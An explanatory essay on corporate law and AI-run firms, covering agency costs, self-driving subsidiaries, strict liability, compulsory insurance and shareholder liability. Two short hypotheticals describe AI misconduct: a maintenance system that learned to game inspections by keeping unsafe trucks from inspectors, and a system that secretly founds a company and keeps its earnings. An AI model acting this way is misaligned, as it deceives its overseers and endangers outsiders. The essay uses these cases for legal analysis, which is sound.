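# The self-driving corporation argument in corporate law

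## Why corporate law is built around conflicts between owners and managers

Corporate law is the set of rules that govern how people set up, own and run companies. The self-driving corporation argument is that as AI systems take over the management of firms, conflicts between managers and shareholders will matter less, and corporate law should turn to the harm firms do to everyone else. Armour and Eidenmüller (2020) proposed this in *Self-Driving Corporations?* as a revision of the prevailing view, which is that corporate law exists mainly to lower the costs of doing business together. On that view, much of corporate law deals with the risk that managers will use the money shareholders entrust to them for themselves.

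### Companies, shareholders and managers

Almost all large firms in market economies are business corporations, or companies. *Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017), the opening chapter of the comparative textbook *The Anatomy of Corporate Law*, lists five features that companies have everywhere. The company is a legal person, its owners have limited liability, they can transfer their shares, a board manages it on their behalf, and control and profits go to those who put in the capital.

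Shareholders provide the capital, vote for the directors, and have a claim to whatever remains after the firm has paid its workers, suppliers and lenders. The directors sit on the board, which approves major decisions and hires the officers, meaning the chief executive and the other senior managers who run the business day to day. One person may fill all these roles in a very small company, but in a large listed company thousands of shareholders who have never met depend on a handful of officers, with the board in between.

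Legal personality means that the company itself can own property, make contracts and go to court. Armour and colleagues treat the phrase as a handy label for those powers and see no reason to infer other human attributes from it. The core of legal personality is a separate pool of assets, so if a shareholder goes bankrupt, her personal creditors cannot seize the company's trucks.

Limited liability works in the opposite direction, protecting shareholders' personal assets from the company's creditors. Someone who puts $10,000 into a company that fails with $5 million of unpaid debts loses only the $10,000. Because their losses are capped, investors can spread their savings over many firms without watching any of them closely. They accept a lower return in exchange, which makes capital cheaper for the firm. A company can also limit its own liability by placing one line of business in a subsidiary,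 a separate company whose shares it owns.

This defence of limited liability covers people who chose to give the company credit. A bank that doubts a borrower can charge more interest or refuse the loan. A cyclist hit by the company's truck had no such choice, and if the company is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for her injuries, she cannot recover the rest from the shareholders. Armour and colleagues therefore limit their case for limited liability to contracts. They doubt that the corporate form needs it against accident victims, or that society benefits from it there.

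### What agency costs are

Adam Smith complained in 1776 that the directors of joint-stock companies, who manage other people's money, would never watch over it as carefully as partners watch over their own. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) built an economic theory on the same observation. It defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people (the principal) engage another (the agent) to perform a service that involves delegating some decisions. If both sides look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes put his ahead of the principal's.

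They define agency costs as the sum of three items. The first is the principal's spending on monitoring, which includes audits, budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes. The second is the agent's spending on bonding, meaning guarantees that he will not harm the principal or will compensate her if he does. Neither kind of spending can make the agent's decisions perfect at no cost, so some still fall short of what would serve the principal best. The third item, the residual loss, is the money value of that shortfall.

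An example with invented figures shows where the loss comes from and who pays it. A man owns and manages a delivery company worth $1,000,000. He would like a grander office, which he values at $70,000, but the refit would cost the company $100,000 and bring in no business. As sole owner, he would bear the full cost, so he decides against it. He then sells 40 percent of the shares and stays on as manager. His share of the cost is now $60,000, so he orders the refit, and the company's value falls to $900,000.

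On Jensen and Meckling's analysis, the founder also bears the other $40,000, provided the new shareholders saw the refit coming, because they will have offered only $360,000 for their 40 percent. He ends up with that $360,000, a stake worth $540,000 and an office he values at $70,000, for a total of $970,000, compared with the $1,000,000 he began with. The residual loss is the $100,000 fall in the value of the firm; after counting his enjoyment of the office, he is $30,000 worse off. He would do better to pay $10,000, a bonding cost, for an outside audit that ruled out such spending. Buyers would then give him the full $400,000 for their shares, and he would finish with $990,000.

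A manager is more tempted to spend the company's money on perquisites as his stake shrinks. In Jensen and Meckling's illustration, a manager who holds 95 percent of the stock keeps spending until the last dollar of perquisites is worth only 95 cents to him. A manager with 1 percent would keep spending until it was worth only one cent. They suspect the larger problem is that a manager with a small stake has less reason to search for profitable ventures or learn about new technologies, since he would do all the work and others would get most of the gain.

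### The three conflicts

Armour, Hansmann and Kraakman (2009) apply this analysis to corporate law as a whole in *Agency Problems, Legal Strategies, and Enforcement*, a chapter from an earlier edition of the *Anatomy*. They use "agency problem" more broadly than a lawyer would, for any situation in which one party's welfare depends on what another party does. The agent usually knows more than the principal, so the principal cannot easily check that she is getting what the agent promised. They find three such problems in business firms.

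The first conflict is between owners and hired managers, as in the office refit. The second is between a controlling shareholder and the minority. A family with 60 percent of the votes might have the company buy land from a relative at twice its market price, and the other shareholders would bear 40 percent of the loss. The third is between the firm, including its owners, and the people it contracts with: creditors, employees and customers. A company that borrows money and promptly pays it out to shareholders as a dividend puts its owners' interests ahead of its lenders', much as the manager put his own interests ahead of the shareholders'.

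The conflict that matters most depends on who owns the shares. In the United States and Britain, many listed companies have no controlling shareholder, and scattered investors find it hard to act together against managers. In much of continental Europe and in Brazil, listed companies have traditionally had a controlling family, firm or state owner. Such an owner can control managers without much help from the law, so minority shareholders worry mainly about the owner. Viewing corporate law as a contest between managers and shareholders therefore fits some countries better than others, even by the textbook's account.

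### The tools and the motives behind them

For the conflict between managers and owners, lawmakers have several tools, and most of them work through something the manager wants or fears.

Fiduciary duties require directors to act loyally and with care. They are open standards because a list of forbidden deals would leave gaps that managers could exploit. Courts decide afterwards whether a director acted in good faith, or whether a deal between the company and an insider was fair. Such a duty changes a director's behaviour beforehand only if she considers the possibility of a lawsuit and fears it. She may fear the damages, or what people will think of her. Armour and colleagues include lost social standing and shame among the sanctions that keep corporate actors honest.

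Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that organisations whose managers do not bear the financial risk keep these agency problems in check by having some people initiate and carry out decisions and others ratify and monitor them. In a company, the officers do the former and the board does the latter. But directors are agents too, which raises the question of why they would monitor well. The usual answer is the independent director, who stands to gain nothing personally from a bad decision. Armour and colleagues assume that, without that financial conflict, conscience, pride and reputation will guide her. Economists call these motives "low-powered" because they are less sharply focused than money, though Armour and colleagues think they matter more for most people, most of the time.

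Incentive pay strengthens a manager's financial motive rather than weakening it. A chief executive with stock options gets richer when the share price rises, so she has a personal reason to raise it. American law has long been favorable to such schemes, while some other countries restrict them. They depend on the manager wanting to be rich, and they reward anything that improves the measure her pay is tied to.

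Shareholders elect the directors and can remove them, and the board can replace the officers. These powers influence managers only if they want to keep their jobs. Takeovers add to the pressure because, when a company does badly and its share price is low, a buyer can acquire enough shares to install new management. Even the threat of a takeover can discipline managers.

Shareholder approval depends less on managers' motives than other legal tools do. Fundamental decisions such as mergers require a shareholder vote, and a court can refuse to recognise a decision that the company took without one. But shareholders vote using information that managers supply, and the honesty of that information still depends on auditors with reputations to protect and on the threat of legal action. Corporate law therefore relies heavily, but not entirely, on human motives, which matters for any argument about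 what happens when the manager is no longer human.

### Why harm to outsiders falls to other law

The cyclist hit by the truck is not a party to any of the three conflicts. Unlike lenders, employees and customers, she never agreed to deal with the company. The self-driving corporation argument is mainly about outsiders, meaning people who neither own nor manage a firm, and especially those, like her, whom the firm injures without having dealt with them.

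Armour and colleagues, in their 2017 chapter, say that corporate law should serve the welfare of everyone a firm affects, including local communities and those who benefit from the natural environment. They still concentrate on the firm's contracting parties, and they give an argument from consent for doing so. Lenders, workers and customers deal with a company only if they expect to gain, and shareholders receive what is left after the company has given these people what it promised them. A company that seeks returns for its shareholders will therefore generally make the people it deals with better off too. Armour and colleagues call this an empirical claim on which reasonable people differ, and they reject the cruder view that shareholder gains are good in themselves. They think a body of law that let shareholders gain $1 by costing creditors or employees $2 would have little to recommend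 it.

The argument from consent does not apply to the cyclist, so the standard account leaves her to other bodies of law. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, lets injured people sue for compensation. Environmental statutes limit pollution, and antitrust law and financial regulation address other harms. Armour and Eidenmüller's reason for this division is that rules against harming others should bind all actors equally, whether or not they are corporations. A partnership's waste can poison a river just as a company's can, and a rule found only in corporate law would not apply to the partnership.

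Defenders of the division acknowledge that it has weak points. Companies lobby to loosen the rules that constrain them, so they partly shape the outside law on which the division depends. Limited liability, itself a rule of corporate law, can leave a tort claim worth very little. Lawmakers also sometimes depart from the division, and since the 2008 financial crisis they have shown renewed interest in using corporate law to protect people outside the firm. Some scholars would give the field that wider purpose from the start.

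### Errors, misspecified goals and misaligned goals

Lawmakers can guess at the aims of human managers, such as money, position and the good opinion of others. When a firm gives a manager's work to an AI system, the system has the aims that people wrote down for it and those it acquired in training or use, and the two may differ. Suppose the delivery company has an AI system schedule truck maintenance, and the owners want low repair bills without unsafe trucks on the road.

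The system may have the right goal and still make an error. For example, it may misread data from a faulty sensor and clear a truck with worn-out brakes. Better sensors and more testing would make such errors rarer.

A misspecified goal is a fault in the instruction. The company's staff tell the system to minimise repair bills and late deliveries but forget to mention accidents. The system reads every sensor correctly and postpones the brake repairs, because a truck in the workshop raises the total it has to minimise and a collision does not. Further testing of its accuracy would find nothing wrong, and the remedy is to rewrite the goal.

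With a misaligned goal, the instruction is sound and includes safe brakes, but the engineers scored the system on inspection reports during training, so it learned to pursue clean reports. While human inspectors check every truck, the trucks with clean reports also have good brakes, so nobody notices the problem. Once the system also controls the inspection schedule, it books the trucks that will pass and keeps the others away from the inspectors. Rewriting the instruction may not help, because the fault is in the goal the system learned. Of the failures described here, this one is closest to the conflict between owners and managers, because the system has the information it needs to do what the owners want but uses it to pursue a different goal.

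In all these cases the truck fails to stop and hits the cyclist. An investigator with only the wreck and the worn brakes could not tell whether the system had made a mistake, followed a bad instruction or pursued a goal that nobody gave it.

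## Armour and Eidenmüller's argument, step by step

In the delivery company, people still run the business, and the AI system only schedules repairs. Armour and Eidenmüller treat this as a separate problem from a company with no people at the top. They complain that legal writers often make strong assumptions about what AI can do without a well-informed account of its limits. So they start with the technology, use the economics of business organisation to work out how it will change firms, and then turn to the law. Their conclusions therefore depend on their 2019 description of AI.

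### Today's AI and tomorrow's AI

Armour and Eidenmüller used "today's AI" to mean systems that help managers make decisions or let them do things they could not do before. "Tomorrow's AI" would replace managers, including those at the top of the firm. They did not expect a smooth transition, because AI research had a history of rapid advances followed by disappointment and funding cuts. They also discounted publicity such as a Hong Kong venture capital firm's 2014 announcement that it had appointed an algorithm named Vital to its board. Legally, Vital was only an observer.

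Most of the business applications Armour and Eidenmüller knew of used supervised learning, which they estimated made up about 95 percent of all machine learning. In supervised learning, people label a large set of examples and the system learns to predict the labels. The delivery company might supply 100,000 old inspection records, each listing a truck's age, mileage and routes, with its brakes marked "worn" or "sound". The system would find the combination of features that best predicted worn brakes, and engineers would test it on records it had not seen.

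In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error and receives a reward when it finds the right answer. DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go by playing many games against itself. Armour and Eidenmüller thought the method worked only where someone could clearly specify the whole payoff structure. The rules of Go determine who has won, but the delivery company has no comparable rule for judging whether a cheap repair was a success. The saving appears this month, while the company may not lose the customer until next year.

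Because of these limits, they did not expect today's AI to replace senior executives. Machine learning needs many past cases that resemble the one at hand. A firm has plenty of these for sales leads or job applications, but it may decide only once whether to merge with its main rival. The expert estimates they cite for when AI will match humans in every dimension of intelligence ranged from a decade to two centuries.

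Armour and Eidenmüller's account of the technology is out of date. Fagan (2026) notes in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that language models now carry out technical research, write computer code and help to discover drugs, and that some systems need only very general guidance. Faster progress does not undermine the argument as a whole, since it brings tomorrow's AI nearer. It matters more for the claim that algorithms pursue the goals people set. That claim was easier to accept when people had to supply every label or specify every payoff, and experiments are needed to test whether it holds for present systems.

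### Data governance and strategic agency costs

Armour and Eidenmüller expect today's AI to reduce many ordinary agency costs. They write that automated decision processes "do not lack fidelity". Suppose the delivery company has forty depot managers, each of whom chooses a local garage for repairs. Most choose the best value, but a few choose a cousin's garage. If one system allocates all the repairs, the company no longer has to monitor forty people's choices, and the system has no relatives to favour.

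But someone has to decide what data the system learns from, which model to use, how to test it and what it should predict. Armour and Eidenmüller call the oversight of these decisions "data governance". These decisions take judgment. For instance, the data that are easiest to get may be unsuitable. Many developers have trained software on the emails of the failed energy company Enron because a US regulator published them, but the emails were almost two decades old and written in the American business idiom of their time. A large firm can train a model on its own records instead, as far as privacy and copyright law allow. A small firm may have too few records and depend on an outside supplier.

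Testing also requires deciding which mistakes matter more. Precision is the share of the system's warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it catches. In an invented example, 50 of a fleet's 1,000 trucks have worn brakes. If engineers set a high warning threshold, the system flags 40 trucks, 36 of them correctly. Its precision is 90 percent and its recall 72 percent, and 14 dangerous trucks stay on the road. If they set a low threshold, it flags 100 trucks, 49 of them correctly. Precision falls to 49 percent, so mechanics inspect 51 trucks unnecessarily, but recall rises to 98 percent and the system misses only one dangerous truck.

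An executive whose bonus depends on low repair bills would prefer the high threshold, and the board might never learn that there was a choice. A depot manager could waste money at one depot, but this executive's decision affects every truck in the fleet. Armour and Eidenmüller call agency costs of this kind "strategic", because decisions by a few people can affect the performance of the whole firm.

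Armour and Eidenmüller therefore do not predict that total agency costs will fall, writing that they "may not decrease, rather just change shape". In a footnote, they suggest that managers or directors might use AI to entrench themselves in their jobs, or might run a surveillance algorithm in clear breach of privacy law.

Human directors therefore have more to do at this stage. Under the law of Delaware, a leading state for American companies, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting whether the company is obeying the law, and must follow up on warning signs. Courts hold them liable only for failures egregious enough to cast doubt on their good faith. Armour and Eidenmüller accept that leniency for ordinary business decisions, such as whether to build a model or buy one, but think it gives directors too little reason to take care when poor data governance would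 hurt people outside the firm.

Armour and Eidenmüller also see a case for a separate board committee on data governance, staffed by independent directors with technical expertise. In 2013, only 3 percent of US public companies had a technology committee. Independent directors often know too little about a particular business to add much, but they think this matters less on such a committee. Machine learning works best on problems that many firms share, so a director who has seen it used elsewhere can ask useful questions.

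### The self-driving subsidiary

Once AI replaces the directors, this duty of oversight binds nobody. Armour and Eidenmüller expect that to happen first in self-driving subsidiaries, which are companies owned by a parent company, run by AI and limited to one narrow function. No integrated system for managing a whole firm existed in 2019, but a system that was worse than a human at most things could still run a company that needed only what the system did well. Candidates include a special purpose vehicle, which a bank might set up solely to hold a pool of loans, and a company that operates a taxi.

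A firm with driverless taxis could put each car into its own company. Software would drive the car, and an algorithm would also run the business by taking bookings, sending bills and deciding where the car should go. The parent company would be more productive if the technology worked, and it could easily see how each taxi was performing. It would also limit its liability.

Suppose the firm owns 100 taxis worth $30,000 each and has no other assets and no insurance. If one company owns all the taxis, a cyclist hit by one of them can collect a $2 million claim in full, because the taxis are worth $3 million together. If a separate company owns each taxi, she can collect at most $30,000, the value of the taxi that hit her. That taxi's company is judgment-proof for the rest, and limited liability protects the parent company.

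The structure also gives the firm less reason to be careful. Suppose better brakes would cost $5,000 per car and remove a 1 in 100 chance of such an accident. They would prevent $20,000 of expected harm, so fitting them would benefit society. But the taxi's company can lose no more than its $30,000 car, so the brakes would reduce its expected loss by only $300. If its owners had set an algorithm to maximise the company's value, the algorithm would reject the brakes.

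Human owners can split a fleet in the same way, and Armour and Eidenmüller say the problem is not new. They expect autonomous AI to make it worse by removing a safeguard. A human manager who refused the brakes might have to answer for it personally, but in a self-driving subsidiary there is "no longer a point of human contact" for the people it injures. Courts sometimes disregard a company's separate existence and make its shareholders pay, which is called piercing the corporate veil. But courts reserve this for abuses of the corporate form, and Armour and Eidenmüller do not think it an efficient answer to ordinary accidents. Investors in the parent can still take action against its directors for automating the subsidiary, but that protects the investors' money and does not compensate the cyclist.

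### The five steps

Armour and Eidenmüller do not number their argument, but it runs through five claims.

1. *Automation removes managers who have interests of their own.* Where algorithms outperform humans, it would be inefficient to keep the humans. Competition will at some point force firms to operate without human decision-makers, if the law permits it.

2. *The algorithms that replace them do as they are told.* Human managers follow their own interests, which may differ from everyone else's. By contrast, "algorithms pursue set goals, precisely and thoroughly". They act in neither good faith nor bad, and "simply optimize a given goal function".

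3. *Goal-setting therefore displaces managerial conflict as the central question.* If the algorithm will carry out whatever goal it has, the outcome depends on which goal people give it and how they resolve clashes between goals. Traditional agency problems "take a back seat".

4. *Without human managers, personal liability no longer restrains harm to outsiders.* Nobody inside the company has to fear a lawsuit, and the company itself may have too little money to pay.

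5. *So the law should become more public and regulatory.* Lawyers have viewed the enterprise as "primarily private and facilitative". The authors expect them to move "towards a more public, and regulatory, conception of the law governing corporate activity".

The case for protecting outsiders holds whether or not algorithms follow instructions. A company with one taxi and no human managers leaves the cyclist uncompensated even if its software did exactly what the parent instructed. The claim that algorithms follow instructions is the main reason to think that shareholders can worry less about whoever runs their company. If it is false, lawmakers will have to protect outsiders while still dealing with conflicts between the firm's owners and whatever manages it for them.

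Even perfectly obedient algorithms would remove only one of the three traditional conflicts, the one between owners and hired managers. By Armour and Eidenmüller's own account, the conflict between shareholders and creditors would get worse, because self-driving subsidiaries make it easier to take risks at other people's expense. They do not discuss the conflict between a controlling shareholder and the minority. A family with 60 percent of the votes could presumably choose the algorithm's goal, and an obedient algorithm would then serve the family more reliably than a manager with scruples would.

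The loss of personal liability also removes an uncertain amount of restraint. If Delaware's duty of oversight is as weak as Armour and Eidenmüller say, directors already had little to fear from it. But they have other reasons to be careful. Petrin (2026) points out in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* that harm to third parties can lead to direct claims against directors and officers as well as the company.

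Petrin sees the change as more gradual. He argues that AI has not yet transformed directors' duties, and that courts can usually trace harm to something a company did badly, such as testing or supervision. He suggests that AI may eventually move the law towards holding the company itself accountable, with managers' personal fault playing only "a marginal role". Armour and Eidenmüller see the loss of personal liability as a gap that regulation must fill, whereas Petrin thinks direct corporate liability suits AI better. His approach works well when the company can pay, but victims can recover only $30,000 from a company whose sole asset is a taxi worth that much.

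The fifth step must also overcome the traditional objection that rules against harming others should bind everyone equally and so do not belong in corporate law. The taxi example suggests that tort law cannot solve the problem alone, because corporate law supplies the limited liability that lets the parent split its fleet. Sarro and Waitzer (2026), in *Coming Disruptions in Corporate Law*, make a broader case for the same conclusion. They argue that automation increases corporate power and the accompanying risk of harm, and they call the notion that corporate law operates in isolation from the surrounding law "untenable". They expect AI to help directors oversee companies and to help shareholders make better use of their rights, so their argument does not require managers to disappear.

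Armour and Eidenmüller's final step is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. They argue that if the law does not require companies to have human directors, it must protect investors and outsiders in other ways, and they favour strict liability with compulsory insurance. If the law does require human directors, the purpose of the requirement will change from helping firms lower their costs to ensuring that a human is responsible for overseeing them.

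The forecast is less secure. Armour and Eidenmüller expect countries to compete for AI investment with lax rules, at least in the short run, which would delay the shift they predict. They saw no immediate need for regulation when they wrote, but they advised lawmakers to start thinking about it well before the technology arrived.

### Writing down the goal

Human managers can work under vague instructions. German law requires the management board of a stock corporation to act in the company's best interests and gives the board considerable discretion over what that means. An algorithm would need more exact instructions. Someone would have to decide how much the share price should count and over what period, which other aims to include, how to measure them, and which should take priority when they conflict. Armour and Eidenmüller think this is easier where the law recognises shareholder value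 as the only goal than where companies must balance several groups' interests.

Armour and Eidenmüller expect the exercise to become controversial because it brings into the open choices that managers now make case by case. They do not find it obvious that lawmakers will, or should, give algorithms the discretion that human managers enjoy. One reason is that algorithms pursue their goals so rigidly. A human manager ordered to cut the repair bill knows without being told that the trucks still need working brakes. An algorithm might pursue an extremely one-sided goal to the end. They ask whether anyone would want a self-driving corporation to run a nuclear power plant mainly to raise its short-term share price.

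The problem is harder because machine learning needs a measurable outcome, and firms already focus too much on what they can quantify, such as turnover, share prices and short-term risks. Armour and Eidenmüller call this "dashboard myopia" and expect AI to make it worse. Firms are then likely to neglect matters such as ethical considerations, long-term risks and the effects of their policies on outsiders. The delivery company knows its repair bill to the cent but has no comparable figure for the danger its trucks pose to cyclists. An algorithm could therefore be worse for outsiders than a manager if it pursues its goals more thoroughly, unless someone has found a way to include outsiders' interests in those goals.

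Armour and Eidenmüller connect this to "goal alignment", a central topic in debates about the future of AI. They describe it as the challenge of determining an application's objective function, the quantity it tries to maximise, and making sure that it corresponds to desirable human values. That description covers misspecified goals, such as a repair target that leaves out accidents. They also accept that an algorithm with a good goal can make mistakes and even break the law. Their account does not cover misaligned goals. These bear most directly on their second step, because a system with a misaligned goal does not pursue the goal its owners set, however carefully they chose it.

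### Fagan's route through trust law

Fagan reaches a similar view of the manager's future, but his argument depends on whether firms will still need a manager's judgment, while Armour and Eidenmüller rely on the loyalty of algorithms. Owners delegate decisions because they cannot foresee everything. A manager ordered to buy raw materials at a fixed price would overpay if the market fell. An order to buy at the lowest price would avoid this but might tie the company to a supplier with shoddy goods or a restless workforce. A manager with discretion can take all of this into account.

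Delegation becomes less valuable once owners can compute the best decision, or have a machine do so continuously. Fagan's main example is an email newsletter. Software collects articles from the web, sorts them by topic, sends them to subscribers and takes their payments. It can also adjust the selection based on what readers open and share. The owner then has almost nothing left to delegate to a human.

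In such a business, the duties of loyalty and care matter less because they govern how managers use discretion. The manager "begins to resemble more of a trustee than a director". A trustee holds property for other people's benefit and must look after it according to the terms of the trust. Fagan expects the law to depend less on business judgment and more on how well managers protect what they hold. The newsletter's manager, for instance, would make few strategic decisions but would still have to keep the subscribers' payments safe.

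He also expects oversight to shrink. A board that offers automated tax advice might at first ask human specialists to check the software whenever the rules changed. If the software became better than the specialists, the directors could do their duty by making sure it stayed better, perhaps just by updating it. Accountants, similarly, aren't expected to check a pocket calculator by hand. Parts of a business that can run on rules could become separate entities with a duty of obedience, or duty to follow instructions, which would make them much like self-driving subsidiaries.

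Like Armour and Eidenmüller, Fagan expects managerial discretion to lose its central place in the law, but he looks to trust law, which protects beneficiaries. A trustee could fulfil every duty to them even if a newsletter held in trust defamed someone else. Trust law is also strict about loyalty, so conflicts of interest would still matter wherever a human held the property. Fagan discusses the move to trust law only briefly, without working out which rules would apply, and he acknowledges that every corporation today still relies on managerial discretion. Machines will not be able to compute everything a company has to decide as long as some changes remain unforeseeable.

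Most of Fagan's article concerns ownership, and its main hypothetical fits badly with the idea that algorithms pursue set goals. In the hypothetical, a company called Parent, Inc. builds an AI system to find gaps between existing patents and gives it a general instruction to generate profit. Without telling Parent, the system sets up a company called Orphan, Inc., uses unreported inventions to develop a medical product, and keeps the earnings. Fagan notes that existing law would probably not allow a company with no legal person behind it, but he assumes for the sake of argument that it would.

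Fagan would give Orphan, Inc. to Parent under the doctrine of accession, by which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. Parent would then have a reason to invest in such systems, and the law could hold it strictly liable for what they did. If nobody could trace a system to its creator, Fagan would generally let the first person to gain control of it own it, and would offer a bounty where the effort would not otherwise be profitable. He wants there always to be an identifiable owner to pay taxes and damages.

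He is much less worried than Armour and Eidenmüller about cases where the owner is already known. He thinks companies without managers are unlikely to upset existing patterns of accountability, because courts can use established rules, including veil-piercing, to reach the companies' creators. The fleet of 100 taxis is a hard case for that view because the parent is known, yet the cyclist still collects no more than $30,000 unless a court finds an abuse of the corporate form.

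## The rules they propose for harm to outsiders

Armour and Eidenmüller propose rules for companies that have no human directors and possibly very little money. The rules address "algorithmic failure", which they define as an unlawful act that is triggered by an algorithm and causes physical or financial harm. They would limit the goals such a company may pursue, make it pay for the failures that still happen, and require it to carry insurance so that it can pay. Lawmakers who disliked compulsory insurance could make the shareholders pay instead.

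### A corridor of permitted goals

In many countries, anyone who meets a fixed list of conditions has a right to form a company, and the registrar does not judge whether the business is a good idea. Armour and Eidenmüller would keep this system but add a condition for companies controlled by an algorithm. The algorithm's goals would have to fall within a "corridor" of permissible goals. The founders would declare that the goals met this condition when they registered the company, and the company would have to stay within the corridor for as long as it existed. If it did not, the authorities would wind it up and strike it off the register.

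They do not say what the corridor should contain. For instance, a legislature might let a taxi company maximise profit only if its algorithm also had to keep accidents below some rate. Someone would then have to choose the rate and decide how to count a near miss, so measuring outsiders' interests would still be difficult. A founder's declaration also covers only the goal that people wrote down, not one the system picked up in training.

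A stricter system would let the registrar admit only "socially acceptable" companies and monitor their business afterwards. Armour and Eidenmüller reject this because founders could not be sure of getting permission, and some would abandon ventures that were risky but profitable. Officials might also restrict business arbitrarily, which could raise human rights problems. The objection is weaker for very dangerous activities. Governments already license nuclear power plants, whoever runs them, and a country could keep doing so while letting anyone form a company.

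### Strict liability

A company whose goals lie well inside the corridor can still injure someone. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, it pays only if the victim shows that it failed to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability makes it pay for the harm even if it was careful.

Armour and Eidenmüller favour strict liability, partly because a negligence rule would leave many victims without compensation. Petrin argues that even people who could have influenced an AI system's output may not have understood or foreseen it, so a victim will struggle to show that any of them was at fault. Courts would also find it hard to decide how much care is enough.

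Negligence also does not control how much of a risky activity people undertake. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a taxi company might send empty cars around the city all night so that one is always close to the next passenger. If the cars drive carefully, the company owes nothing in negligence to the cyclists they hit, so it has no financial reason to consider whether the extra miles are worth the risk to cyclists. Under strict liability, it would have to count those injuries as a cost of the service.

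Strict liability gives companies less reason to innovate, and Armour and Eidenmüller leave each country to decide how much risk it will accept. They oppose one compromise, a defence in the 1985 European directive on defective products. It allowed a producer to escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. They think such a defence turns strict liability back into negligence. It would be especially generous to producers of systems that learn, since some of those systems' faults are discovered only in use.

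Armour and Eidenmüller's definition makes a company strictly liable for its algorithm's unlawful acts, but a court must still decide what makes an algorithm's act unlawful. They leave that question, and the question of who has to prove what, to each country's law. If a cyclist had to show that the taxi broke a traffic rule, she might have to reconstruct what its software did. In that case, strict liability would save her less work than it seems to.

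### Insurance for a company that cannot pay

Strict liability influences a company only to the extent that the company has something to lose, which is why the company with a single $30,000 taxi would refuse better brakes. In a hypothetical example, a parent company puts a fleet of driverless taxis into a subsidiary with assets of $2 million. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that a software fault will cause $10 million of harm, so the expected harm is $100,000 a year. The subsidiary could remove the risk for $50,000 a year, but it refuses because it can lose no more than its $2 million, an expected loss of $20,000 a year. Insurance could change this choice.

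Armour and Eidenmüller would require self-driving companies to buy a minimum amount of liability insurance, possibly more in dangerous lines of business. A company without human directors might have to prove it had this insurance before registering. Suppose the law requires the taxi subsidiary to insure the full $10 million. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit, the premium would be $100,000 a year without the precaution and nothing with it. The subsidiary can then spend $50,000 to save $100,000, so it takes the precaution.

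That result depends on the amount of cover and on whether the insurer can tell a safe company from a dangerous one:

| Insurance | Expected yearly cost without the precaution | Expected yearly cost with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $50,000 | Refuse |
| $10 million, priced by risk | $100,000 | $50,000 | Accept |
| $1 million, priced by risk | $30,000 | $50,000 | Refuse |
| $10 million, same premium either way | $100,000 | $150,000 | Refuse |

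With only $1 million of insurance, the premium is $10,000, and the subsidiary still risks losing its own $2 million. The precaution would be the cheaper choice only if the law required more than $3 million of insurance.

In the last row, the insurer cannot see whether the subsidiary has taken the precaution, so it charges $100,000 either way. Insurance of this kind can make a company less careful than it would be with no insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the precaution cost only $15,000, an uninsured subsidiary would take it to avoid an expected loss of $20,000, but a fully insured one would not, because only the insurer would benefit.

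To price the risk, the insurer must know which precautions the company has taken, and it must keep checking because a software update can remove a safeguard overnight. It would need test results, records of near misses and notice of every important change, most of which the company would hold. Armour and Eidenmüller argue that private insurers know the market and can usually price such risks better than government agencies. This is easier to accept for ordinary traffic accidents, where insurers have decades of claims to learn from, than for a rare failure in a new system.

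Lawmakers must also choose the minimum amount of insurance, and they have set it too low before. In several American cases, including *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (New York, 1966), the owners of taxi businesses put their cabs into companies with few assets and bought only the minimum insurance that state law required. That minimum typically covered a small fraction of the loss in a serious accident, and the courts refused to make the shareholders pay the rest.

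The American hazardous waste industry provides a more encouraging precedent. In the 1970s it consisted largely of small firms with little capital. A 1976 federal law required them to hold minimum assets, liability insurance or both. A 1980 law made the owners and operators of waste sites liable, and courts extended that liability in some circumstances to parent companies, lenders and customers. The industry then shifted to fewer, larger firms with substantial capital. Because both laws were in force, the improvement is evidence for combining insurance with wider liability rather than for relying on insurance alone.

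Armour and Eidenmüller do not think a high minimum capital requirement would be a good substitute. A company in trouble may already have lost the capital meant to protect its creditors. A requirement high enough to help would also keep new firms out of the market. The taxi subsidiary would need $10 million in assets to cover an accident it expects once in a hundred years. An insurer can spread that risk over many companies and charge each a premium.

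### Making the shareholders pay

Armour and Eidenmüller's main alternative comes from Hansmann and Kraakman's 1991 article *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*. Under this rule, called pro rata liability, shareholders would keep their limited liability towards banks, suppliers and others who choose to give the company credit. But if the company could not pay its accident victims, the shareholders would owe the rest in proportion to their shareholdings.

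Hansmann and Kraakman illustrate the rule with a hotel. A wealthy investor owns 5 percent, and two hoteliers with no money own the other 95 percent. A fire causes $200 million more in damage than the company can pay. Under pro rata liability, the investor owes $10 million, and the victims cannot collect the hoteliers' share. Under joint and several liability, the rule that applies to business partners, the investor could owe the entire $200 million. That would be better for the victims, but anyone buying shares would have to worry about how rich the other shareholders were. Hansmann and Kraakman choose pro rata liability mainly because it would work better for listed companies, and they want a single rule for all companies.

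In the illustrative taxi fleet, the parent holds all the shares and would owe the $8 million that the subsidiary could not pay. It would therefore face the full expected loss of $100,000 a year and would want the subsidiary to take the precaution. No regulator would have to set an amount of insurance, and the parent could decide how much of the risk to insure and how much to bear itself. Hansmann and Kraakman consider this flexibility an important advantage over compulsory insurance.

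Shareholders might try to escape liability by selling their shares as soon as they heard about an accident. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule, liability would therefore fall on whoever held the shares when the victims filed their claims or when the managers learned that claims were very likely, whichever came first. If the company dissolved before either date without leaving a successor, its last shareholders would be liable.

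Hansmann and Kraakman reject the seemingly simpler option of piercing the corporate veil more often, because they think any ownership threshold for liability will encourage companies to arrange themselves just below it. If parent companies were liable for their wholly owned subsidiaries, for example, a parent would sell 5 percent of the subsidiary to someone else. If the rule covered every majority shareholder, the parent could keep 49 percent and still control the company as long as the other shareholders were scattered.

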